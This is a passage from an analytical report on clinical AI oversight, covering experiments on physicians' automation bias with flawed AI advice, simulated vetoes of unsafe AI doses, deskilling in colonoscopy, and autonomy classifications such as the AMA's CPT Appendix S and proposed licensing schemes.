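The table also assumes that the clinician corrects every wrong decision she receives and leaves every right one alone. Experiments suggest that she would miss some of the wrong decisions and change some of the right ones.

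### Physicians who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

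Physicians offered flawed ChatGPT recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free ones. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The flawed advice lowered their performance even though reading it was optional. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

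The preprint attributes the gap to automation bias, but it compared physicians given bad advice with physicians given good advice, not with physicians given none. Some physicians might have got the same three cases wrong without any AI. Their errors would then reflect a lack of useful help, not acceptance of a mistake that their own check would have caught. The trial was also small, with results for 44 participants. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

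An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This study also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. But it is hard to believe that trained radiologists would have got only a fifth of the images right by themselves, so much of the fall was probably automation bias.

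Both experiments are relevant to the approval version of the blood pressure software (Level 1 on the 2021 scale, Level 2 on the blood pressure scale), where the patient's safety depends on the doctor noticing a bad proposal. The error rate was far higher than in any product that would be sold, which could affect the results in either direction. Frequent errors might make physicians suspicious, while rare ones might catch them off guard.

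Showing physicians how reliable the AI's advice is can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

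This supports telling a clinician how uncertain a recommendation is, which none of the scales requires. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted errors in one model's answers for other models to find. If all the models had learned the same error, the traffic light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Stopping an unsafe dose in intensive care

The group behind the AI Clinician tested a setup closer to one in which the AI acts and the clinician can stop it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They had a mannequin to examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a bedside nurse played by one of the researchers. Each physician first prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw the AI's recommendation and prescribed again. Finally, they said whether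 they would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI's, and made two of the six unsafe for each physician through extreme overdosing or underdosing. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels in a pilot.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the study's abstract includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but might not have been available at night. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians.

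The nurse then tried three times to persuade each physician to accept one of the unsafe doses. Two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and allowed it. Eye-tracking data from half the group showed that physicians looked longer at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but did not pay more attention to its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor.

These results are fairly encouraging for Level 2 of the 2021 scale, where an expert supervises continuously. But the conditions favoured the physicians, who had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's. They were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. The errors were also extreme, and a dose 20% too high would have been much harder to spot.

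The study provides less evidence about Level 3, where an on-call doctor may not have seen the patient for hours and has no dose of her own in mind. A closer test would call physicians away from other work to a patient they did not know, and measure how long they took to respond as well as what they decided.

The 29% figure is harder to interpret. The physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely for the same patient, so many physicians may have stopped a safe dose because they preferred a different safe one. In that case, stopping it would have done little harm apart from the time it took.

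If both rates apply to the invented referrals, then with 50 referrals the clinician stops about 10 of the 12 wrong doses and about 11 right ones. About 10 wrong doses still reach patients, including the 8 she never saw. With 400 referrals, only about 4 wrong doses reach patients, but she stops about 110 right ones. If she replaces even a few of those with something worse, the extra referrals could do more harm than good.

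### Signing off after the consultation

Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied oversight in which the physician reviews the AI's work afterward. They adapted AMIE to interview patients without giving them a diagnosis or any personal advice. After the interview, AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks to see the patient.

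Despite the delay, this is assistive AI, close to Level 3 on the language model scale, because the patient gets no diagnosis or treatment plan until the physician approves it.

In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor also had the same consultation with an early-career physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on giving advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted the interview. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to an automated rating. The overseers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, 93.3% of the time.

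Independent physicians judged that the overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnostic quality in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. When the early-career physicians conducted the interview, edits improved diagnostic quality in 12. But the overseers consistently corrected facts that AMIE had made up, and they often added tests or moved the patient to more urgent care.

Some of the apparent harm may have been a difference of opinion. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that overseers sometimes edited a note with billing or the patient's understanding in mind, while the raters were thinking about clinical care. Overseers also complained that they could not contact the patient directly, as many doctors would in a doubtful case. The consultations were by text, without the physical examination or shared history that a family doctor relies on.

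Oversight took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but it was still demanding because AMIE wrote longer notes than the humans did. The study spread 60 scenarios over 20 overseers, so it cannot show whether a doctor's editing would get worse over a full day of signing off on AI consultations. A hospital planning to use one doctor that way would need to know this.

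### Whether review removes more errors than it adds

A smaller study had a more favourable result. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans for 200 scenarios after reading an AI's recommendations. The plans moved up a quality tier in 25.5% of scenarios and down in 3.0%. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% and dropped a required diagnostic test in 3.5%. They rejected some of the AI's bad advice, such as a proposal to start thyroid medication before a confirmatory test.

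This need not conflict with the AMIE experiment, because the two measured changes in opposite directions. The nine physicians started with their own plans and moved towards the AI's, while AMIE's overseers started with the AI's work and moved away from it. Both results make sense if the AI was often better than the physicians at these tasks. That would fit a study in which GPT-4 scored 92% alone and physicians using it scored 76%, cited in the JAMA essay by Emanuel and colleagues and reported in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

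The intensive care simulation's results look more favourable to human review partly because the researchers planted the errors. If a third of the recommendations are dangerous, a competent doctor has plenty to correct. Planted errors are a good way to test whether physicians can recognise a bad recommendation, but they cannot show whether the check would benefit a hospital's patients, because a real AI may give doctors far fewer errors to catch.

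How a clinician overrides an AI may also matter if the AI continues working on the case. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared a bare rejection of a clinical AI's first error with a structured correction. In three sets of cases, the AI had resolved the error by its next checkpoint 67–79% of the time after a structured correction and 16–32% of the time after a bare rejection. A bare rejection hardly helped, since the AI resolved 24% of errors with no intervention.

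New potential harm also followed the structured corrections more often (28–33% of cases) than bare rejections (16–25%). Annotators judged that 9% of the corrections carried a risk of their own. This matters most for agents that carry on after an interruption, as at Level 3 of the dentistry scale. A clinician who corrects such an agent should check what it does next. At the approval levels, she can avoid the problem by writing the order herself.

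### Skill after routine use

A clinician who takes over from an AI needs to be able to do the task without it. Colonoscopy provides the best evidence on whether routine AI use weakens that ability, because doctors can switch the AI on and off and count what they find. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often experienced doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% before the doctors' clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else at the clinics may have changed over the same period.

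Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

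| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After they stopped, their results were about the same as at the start, adjusted for differences between patients. The study could have missed a modest decline, though, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had also gained about a year and a half of experience since the first phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some decline.

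Both studies may be right. The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

That would not help much at Level 3, because an on-call clinician takes over while the AI is still in daily use. Budzyń's doctors were closer to this position, but they still performed every colonoscopy themselves and the AI only pointed things out. They therefore had far more practice than a doctor whose AI adjusts hundreds of doses a month and consults her on eight. Those eight would also tend to be the hard ones. The simulation training that Bitterman, Aerts and Mak suggested in 2020 could give her some of the missing practice if it included ordinary dose changes as well as emergencies.

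## Classifications used for devices, billing and licensing

Most of the people who proposed these scales wanted them to guide decisions about real products. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak hoped to inform regulation, Festor and colleagues wanted stricter safety requirements at higher levels, and participants in PHTI's workshop wanted more evidence at higher levels. So far, the scales seem to have influenced later papers more than regulators, insurers or licensing boards.

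A limited search found no regulator that had adopted a five- or six-level autonomy scale for clinical AI. The search did not cover every country's guidance, so a regulator may have adopted one.

The European Union classifies medical software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could do. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Rule 11 of the EU device regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default. The software moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. These classes account for the severity of harm, which the 2020 levels leave out, but two programs for dosing a blood thinner could be in the same class even if a doctor approves every dose in one and none in the other.

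Surgical robots come closer to having a standard scale. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified every surgical robot the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, calls their five levels the most widely adopted system, though the adopters appear to be researchers. It reports that 86% of the robots were at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% were at Level 3. Lee and colleagues assigned the levels themselves and complained that regulatory frameworks had not kept pace with the robots.

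### How much of the decision a device takes over

David Lyell of Macquarie University in Sydney and his colleagues looked for machine learning devices that were meant for clinicians and had FDA approval by February 2020 in *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021). They could not search the FDA's databases for machine learning directly, so they found 137 candidates online and then read the approval documents. This left 49 devices, most approved since 2018.

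The researchers took the driving levels as one starting point, but reduced them to three.

| Level | Division of work | Devices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The device and the clinician both do the task, and the clinician decides | 23 | Marking possible cancers on a mammogram |
| Autonomous information | The device supplies information that the clinician uses in deciding | 12 | Measuring how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat |
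| Autonomous decision | The device makes the decision, and the clinician or the device acts on it | 14 | Moving a suspected stroke to the top of the reading list |

They also recorded the furthest step each device automated, using the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had described in 2000. Four devices only helped to acquire information, 14 analysed it, 29 selected a decision and 2 carried one out. Selecting a decision was not enough for a device to count as autonomous, since 29 devices did so but only 14 were at the top level.

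A device's classification often depended on the wording of its approval. Six devices reported whether a patient had a disease, and five of them were classed as assistive because their approvals left the final decision to the clinician or limited how far anyone could rely on the result. The approval for the sixth, IDx-DR, had no such limits.

Lyell's levels specify whether the clinician has to repeat the device's work or may use the result, which a driving-style number can leave unclear. This matters for staffing as well as safety, because a hospital that buys an assistive mammogram reader still needs a radiologist to examine every image.

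Surprisingly, most of the devices at the top level were triage tools, including the stroke alert from Viz.AI that the American Medical Association's board had described as assistive. Festor and colleagues put such alerts at Level 1. The high and low classifications are both reasonable because they concern different decisions. The software selects by itself which scan to flag to a specialist first, but the specialist still decides whether the patient has had a stroke.

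Two of the researchers rated the devices independently and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (intraclass correlation 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), but less well on the stage of the decision (0.70). Most of the medical scales have weaker evidence of consistency. However, the raters belonged to the team that wrote the categories, and the approval documents often stated who was responsible, so hospital staff working from a sales brochure might agree less.

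The study also covers only how manufacturers intended the devices to be used, not how clinicians use them. In Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed*, Lyell compared medical devices with cars that are marketed as self-driving but need constant attention, and said that clinicians should always be responsible for decisions made with AI. This is hard to apply to IDx-DR, because a general practitioner who cannot read retinal photographs cannot check the result.

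These counts are out of date. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools by late 2025, mostly for narrow tasks. I found no newer count that uses Lyell's three levels. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum hosts a presentation of the levels (IMDRF, 2022), but that does not mean it has adopted them.

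### What happens if the physician does nothing

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American clinicians use to report and bill for their services. Its AI taxonomy, Appendix S of the code set, helps applicants and the CPT panel choose the right words for services that involve AI. The panel accepted a revised version in May 2026, and AMA's *How CPT codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* gives the revised definitions as follows.

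| Category | What the software produces | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a derived measure or a conclusion | Interprets the data and reports on it |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without a conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Decides whether to implement or reject it |
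| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that is about to take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews performance and may intervene |

Software that only averaged the home readings of the patient on amlodipine would be assistive, because averaging does not count as a new measure under the taxonomy. If it turned the readings into a validated score for his risk of stroke, it would be augmentative.

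When software proposes doubling a patient's 5 mg dose, the proposal is classed as autonomous, and its level depends on what happens next. At Level I, the patient stays on 5 mg until the doctor agrees. At Level II, the software might alert the doctor at noon that it will send the patient the new instruction at six unless she objects. At Level III, the software sends the instruction at once, and the doctor checks the patient's readings over the following weeks to see whether the treatment is working.

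Level II is the most useful addition, because the blood pressure scale has no level at which a doctor has a chance to veto a dose before the patient takes it. If she doesn't respond at Level II, the dose goes ahead, whereas at Level I it does not. The protection depends on what counts as a "reasonable opportunity", which the taxonomy does not define. Six hours might be enough during a working day, but not if the alert arrives at midnight.

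The revision of the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) made the physician's role clearer. Under the earlier wording, Level II software "initiates" diagnosis or management with an opportunity for override, but a physician may still have to act to implement it. This left unclear whether the software's decision took effect if the physician did nothing. At Level III, the physician had to take the initiative to contest what the software had started. The new wording also requires the physician to oversee and review the software's performance, typically over several interventions, rather than wait for a complaint.

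"Autonomous" has an unusually broad meaning here. At Level I, nothing happens until a physician judges the software's recommendation, so by the ordinary definition the software is assistive. A hospital that used the billing category to ban autonomous AI would exclude tools that only give advice. The boundary between assistive and augmentative software is also difficult to draw. Assistive software may use phrases such as "risk for", while a risk score is augmentative, so "at risk for heart failure" and "heart failure risk: 72 out of 100" could belong in different categories even though a doctor might respond to both in the same way.

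The categories matter for billing because they affect whose work a code describes. In the 2025 edition, a physician has to interpret and report the output of assistive and augmentative software, but not of autonomous software (the example given is retinal imaging). The revised definition of augmentative software omits this requirement. According to that definition, existing codes usually cover the physician's part, for instance when a doctor considers a risk score during an ordinary visit.

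Unlike the driving-style scales, this taxonomy is in regular use. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that there was only one AI code when the panel first received the taxonomy in 2021, and that there are now 43. The taxonomy's terms appear in the codes themselves, and three of the new codes in AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) are for "augmentative algorithmic analysis" of pancreatic, breast and prostate cancer tissue.

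Officials from the FDA and from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programmes, contributed to the revision, but the classification is not a government scale. Having a code does not guarantee that an insurer will pay. The category also does not show whether the software is safe enough to use without review, which is closer to a licensing question.

### A licence for a limited job

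In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that the United States should license autonomous clinical AI much as it licenses clinicians. The article's opening, reposted in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), defines such systems as agents that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review". Bergman described the proposal's stages in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where he is a senior fellow.

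1. The AI takes all three steps of the American medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, as a resident does, and clinicians review its cases. It has to perform adequately over a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
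4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the AI earns a renewal, and monitoring continues throughout.

The AI would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. The scope condition is an operating-domain rule, which the scales in the previous section lack.

A licence of this kind specifies things that a level does not, including what evidence is required, where the AI may be used and when the licence expires. It could also give the AI more authority to take histories than to prescribe, as in Bergman's example.

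The exam is probably the weakest stage, since Ye and colleagues' doubts about exam scores apply here too. The median is still a demanding standard in one respect, because many of the human test-takers who score below it go on to practise. The supervised period is more informative, but a few hundred patients, as in Utah, would be too few to reveal rare errors.

Supervising an AI is also hard where there are few clinicians. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. He argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only AI working with little or no supervision expands capacity. But someone has to review the first cases, and to be available for handovers for as long as the AI is in use. Doctors elsewhere could do both by video, but they would have less time for their own patients.

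Emanuel supported a supervised stage, and a few months later he and others argued in *JAMA* that supervising doctors can make an AI's results worse. These positions are compatible if the review is meant to measure the AI. Clinicians could record where they disagree with the AI and let independent reviewers decide who was right. If clinicians also changed the AI's decisions before anyone recorded them, the clinic would learn how well the clinicians and the AI perform together, and might license the AI on that basis.

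Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, funded by fees from developers. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of matters such as scope of practice and supervision. Health systems would still have to test each AI on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool whose vendor's good results did not guarantee good performance elsewhere.

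Hospitals check even a licensed doctor's credentials before letting her practise there. In the same interview, Eric Bressman, who had made the case for licensing in 2025, asked what the equivalent would be for AI. He also warned that states experimenting with licences should not let developers set the terms.

### A model bill with levels

Autonomy levels have come closest to legal use in a proposal for state law. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, would license companies to provide care through AI. It has four levels, L0 to L3, and combines them with the type of condition.

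| Condition | Informational AI | Advisory AI | Supervised autonomous AI | Fully autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders tests, drugs or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical and time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 | L2 | L3 |

The bill is more specific than most scales about who is accountable for the AI. The licensed company would need a physician as medical director and insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. Patients would have a right to know that an AI was treating them and could ask for human review.

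The severity of the condition matters less than it appears to from the table. It affects whether advisory software needs a licence, and it can exempt some preventive services. But it doesn't change the level of an AI that acts under supervision, which is L2 whether the AI adjusts a dose of amlodipine or treats a patient in shock.

The exemption for advice is also broad. The bill's definition of advisory AI includes systems that address patients directly and leave the decision to them. An app could suggest to the man on amlodipine that 10 mg might suit him better, and he could take two of his 5 mg tablets that evening. Because high blood pressure is a chronic condition, the app would need no licence under the bill's table, even though no clinician had seen the suggestion.

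The *Clinical AI Services Act* is another version of the bill, from ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for state legislators. Neither version has legal force unless a legislature passes it. The approach conflicts with Bergman's because states would license clinical AI as a professional service instead of leaving it to be regulated federally as a device. If several states passed versions with different exemptions, the same app could need an L2 licence in one state and no licence in another.
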